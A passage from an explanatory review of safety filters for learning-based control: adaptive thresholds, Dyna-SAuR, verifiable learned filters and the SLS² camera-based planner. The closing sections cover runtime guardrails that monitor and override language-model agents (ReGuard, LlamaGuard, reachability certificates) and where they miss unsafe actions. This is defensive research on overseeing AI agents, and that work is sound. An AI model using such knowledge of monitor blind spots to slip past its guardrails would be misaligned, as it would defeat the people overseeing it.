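| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
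| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

This is better evidence for the adaptive rule, because with α = 0.2 it used the backup policy slightly less than the fixed rule did and still had about a quarter as many unsafe steps. But these are steps that the learned value function rated as unsafe, and the published results don't include a count of actual collisions. The car also reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with almost six without one.

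## What if no reliable equations exist?

Most of the methods described so far start from equations of motion and an error bound. For a walking robot whose feet repeatedly strike the ground, there may be no equations accurate enough to keep that bound narrow. For a robot that watches a rope through a camera, it isn't clear which quantities make up the state. In such cases, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the model, the safety filter or both.

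Networks can handle far more variables than grids can. A grid with 100 points for each of 17 state variables would have 10³⁴ points, whereas a network with 17 inputs can be small. But a proof about a learned model applies only to the system the model describes. If the network overestimates the braking force, it's possible to prove that the modelled car stops before the wall even though the real car would hit it. The proof applies to the real car only if there is a bound on the difference between the model and the car, and training a network doesn't provide one. Shih and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their networks on simulations of known equations.

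### Avoiding states the model doesn't know

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns a model, a filter and a policy. Users supply only a definition of failure and some initial data.

The model consists of seven neural networks, whose predictions are similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere. The method treats a prediction as reliable if its uncertainty is below a threshold. In the car example, the networks might make similar predictions about braking on dry road but different ones about a stretch of gravel where the car has never braked. The filter then has to keep the car off the gravel as well as away from the wall.

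The filter trains entirely on motion simulated with the model, so its mistakes do no damage. It earns 1 for every step at which the simulated system is safe and the model is reliable. Leaving this region ends the run and costs 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. If that happens after T steps, the total is

Q = (1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, Q ranges from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for no failure. A value of 0 corresponds to failure after 69 steps. But Q is an average, so it is also 0 for a state from which the robot falls immediately half the time and otherwise never falls.

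In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a straight cut, permits those on one side, and projects the learner's proposal onto that side. For a cart that accepts forces between −1 and 1, the filter might permit only forces above 0.5. A small penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary. The learner then practises the real task with this filter in place and collects new data. This improves the model and enlarges the reliable region, so the next filter can permit more. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a similar loop with Gaussian processes, but they could prove that the system stayed safe.

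The team tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In one, a cart had to reach a distant position while balancing a pole. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to walk as fast as possible while keeping its torso within set limits. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run on the cart task. On both tasks, it failed at least 100 times less often during training than each of three other methods: one that penalizes failures, one that learns a filter through trial and error, and one that ignores safety. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the three safety methods on the cart task and tied with the penalty method on the walker. The method that ignores safety earned more than all three.

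A factor of 100 is large, but the other methods were bound to do badly on this measure because they either learn about failure by failing or ignore it. The count also leaves out the initial data: 30,000 interactions for the cart and four million for the walker, a hundred times as many as the walker collected in each later round. A stabilizing controller or a partly trained walking program produced these data, with a random action at every second step. The comparison is fair in this respect, since the other methods got the same number of uncounted interactions. On real hardware, though, somebody would have to collect all this data without breaking the robot.

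The walker also improved little after the first rounds, and the team concludes that the method has trouble expanding the reliable region when there are many state variables.

The filter tries to keep the system safe with high probability for a limited time, about 100 steps on average, which is less than the safe set requires. The team can't promise safety forever because it allows random disturbances of any size. Agreement among the seven networks also doesn't put a bound on their error. If all seven learned only from dry roads, they could all be wrong about ice in the same way.

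### A trained filter that can still be checked

Large neural networks are hard to verify, so Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train something with more structure. They start from the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger. For a linear system, with

next x = A·x + B·u

the filter's search for a safe plan is a quadratic program with constraints of the form

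H·y + W·x + b ≥ 0

where x is the current state and y the planned sequence of actions. An engineer would normally calculate H, W and b from A and B. Yin and colleagues let reinforcement learning adjust them instead. The reward penalizes constraint violations and changes to the proposed action, and gives a bonus for every step survived. The training program doesn't need to know A or B, but it learns from violations, so this is not safe learning.

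After training, a second program searches every state in a chosen set and every possible controller proposal for the combination that would take the filtered system furthest out of the set. If the next state is inside the set even in this worst case, the set is invariant, whatever the controller proposes. The exact search is usually too hard, but a simpler problem gives a limit on how bad the worst case can be. The certificate holds if that limit is enough to show that the next state stays inside the set; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

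The certificate covers less than the term "model-free" suggests. The search uses A and B, so it requires the linear equations, and it does not account for model error. It assumes that the computer solves the quadratic program exactly, but the fast version of the filter stops after about ten rounds of calculation. It also assumes that the program has a solution in every state of the set. The search would silently skip any state without one.

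Yin and colleagues report constraint violations in simulation but no certificate for any of their test systems. On a cart with a pole, they tried two tasks with four levels of disturbance to the proposed actions, running each setting 100 times. Their filter had no violations. In the hardest balancing test, 85% of steps violated a constraint without a filter, and 9.6% did with an ordinary neural network trained as a filter. The results are good, but 100 runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run. The simulated cart followed nonlinear equations, so a certificate for a linear system would not have covered it.

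The standard predictive filter ran out of plans in the hardest tests. On the cart, it used a linear approximation of the true equations, but it also ran out of plans on a second system that is linear. With an exact model, a suitable terminal set and a first plan, such a filter never runs out of plans, so the results may reflect how the team set up the standard filter more than the method itself. The learned filter's speed advantage is clearer. On the cart, it needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the standard filter.

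### Planning from camera images

The robots in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) have only camera images, with no measured positions or speeds. In the safety tests, one neural network compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers. These numbers and their change since the previous image form an internal state. A second network predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action.

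Their planner, SLS², surrounds each plan with a tube of possible deviations and requires the whole tube to avoid forbidden states. A classifier trained on simulated images labelled safe or unsafe identifies those states. Conformal prediction sets the bound on prediction error, the classifier's threshold and the boundary of the region that resembles the recorded data. The tube must also stay inside this region.

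For a plan of T steps and an accepted failure probability δ, each step's error bound may fail with probability δ/T. With δ = 10% and ten steps, each bound has to hold 99% of the time, so all ten hold together at least 90% of the time. The theorem states that the internal state then stays in the tube, under three conditions:

- The prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.
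- The error bound used along the plan is at least as wide as the one for the states the robot actually visits.
- The feedback controller keeps the system in the tube for every error within the bound. The calculation replaces the network with a linear approximation near the plan and makes no separate allowance for the error this introduces.

The first condition is doubtful because a safety constraint changes how the robot moves. In one task, an arm has to carry a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. Without this limit, the planner tends to lift the cube higher, so the constraint forces motions that may be less common in the recorded data. Keeping the tube in the familiar region reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

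The theorem covers a single plan, 5 or 10 steps long in the safety tests, rather than a whole run with repeated planning. It also doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes, which have their own error probability. The team accepted a 10% chance of error when calibrating the prediction errors on two tasks and 40% on a task with a rope, so the guarantee for the rope's tube is at best 60%.

The table shows how often each method satisfied the constraint in simulation, with about 35 random starts and goals per task.

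| Task | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Learned reachability filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm avoiding a range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm carrying a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Two arms lifting a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The comparison with the same planner is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the tubes. The tubes made little difference on the easiest task but a large difference on the other two. On the rope task, the learned reachability filter did no better than having no safety constraint, and possibly worse. Its value function misjudged which states were safe.

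SLS² reached the goal in 89% of the rope runs, compared with 100% for the planner that ignored the obstacle. Planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step, too slow for the 20 to 50 steps per second at which the team recorded its training data. Nath and colleagues also used two real robot arms to stretch a rope until it matched a goal image, but they used the version of the planner without safety constraints, so the safety results come only from simulation. The networks learn from stored data before the robot starts work, so the method uses learning for safety but involves no online learning that would need to be restricted.

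### From robots to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button on a web page. The usual guardrail for such an agent blocks any proposed output that it classifies as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that blocking can be dangerous too. A car heading for an obstacle will crash if its controller does not steer. They therefore adapt the reachability supervisor, which supplies a safe action in addition to blocking the unsafe one.

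The agent can't observe the true state of the world, so the text it has recently read and written takes the place of the state. Its action is the text it produces. The failure margin measures what happens in the world, whatever the wording of that text. Pandya and colleagues tested three settings, all simulated:

| Setting | What the agent reads | Action | Failure margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Description of the car, road and obstacles | Steer left, right or straight | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge |
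| Shopping | Text of the shopping-cart page | Click to remove an item | Budget minus cart total |
| Driving advice | Same description as for driving | A sentence of advice to the driver | Same as for driving |

Their filter, ReGuard, is a small Llama language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning in the simulators, so that its score for an action approaches

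Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·l + γ·min { l, best Q available at the next step }

where z is the text so far, a the action and l the margin after it. This is the reachability equation with a discount γ of 0.99, which makes it suitable for standard learning algorithms. Suppose an action leaves the car 3 m from an obstacle, but the best score available afterwards is −0.5. Then Q is 0.03 − 0.495, or about −0.47, and the filter rejects the action even though the car is still clear of the obstacle. For the two driving settings, the team added a term that also rewards reaching the goal.

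ReGuard learns from what happens in the simulator instead of guarding against a worst-case error, as the supervisor of Fisac and colleagues does. During operation, ReGuard replaces any proposed action that scores zero or below with its own best action. It needs no access to the agent's parameters, so one filter can protect several agents.

In the driving setting, the car moved at constant speed and couldn't brake. When ReGuard chose every action, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A comparable filter that received the car's exact position instead of a text description reached the goal in 85%. The best general-purpose language model tested, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, reached it in 40%. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier and had no training on the task, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

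ReGuard's main weakness was that it overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail, and would have allowed the rest.

In the shopping setting, the agent had to bring the total below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while ReGuard's small Llama model without the safety training succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference.

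In the third setting, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by a larger language model. ReGuard's instructions included the correct steering action, so the test was whether it could persuade the driver to take that action. When ReGuard gave advice only if it predicted danger, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 45% to 64%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, that share rose from 26% to 42%, but 57% of runs still ended in failure.

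### Blocking compared with recovery

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a guardrail that only blocks, after retraining it on driving data. They tested each guardrail with three Llama agents of different sizes. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because blocking ended the simulation before the crash, and a moving car can't simply be switched off. Agents protected by LlamaGuard reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents, although the team had trained it only once.

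The team then gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy, but the success rate still didn't improve much. One of the policies they tried had reached the goal in 82% of runs when it controlled the car throughout. But LlamaGuard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure, so it often triggered the recovery policy too late to avoid a crash, as with the car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb.

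Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee. Their results are evidence of performance in three simulations and do not prove that the agent stays inside an invariant set. ReGuard depends on simulators that reliably predict whether an action leads to harm, and many tasks given to language-model agents have no such simulator. The definition of safety is also fixed during training, so different safety requirements may call for a new filter. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics card.

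*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims to guarantee an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome when an agent performs a task of limited length. It builds a filter from logs of an agent's past behaviour, without training a network or knowing the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The guarantee holds, with a chosen confidence, for every agent that acts through the filter. The tests used one filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, with that agent and with three language models.
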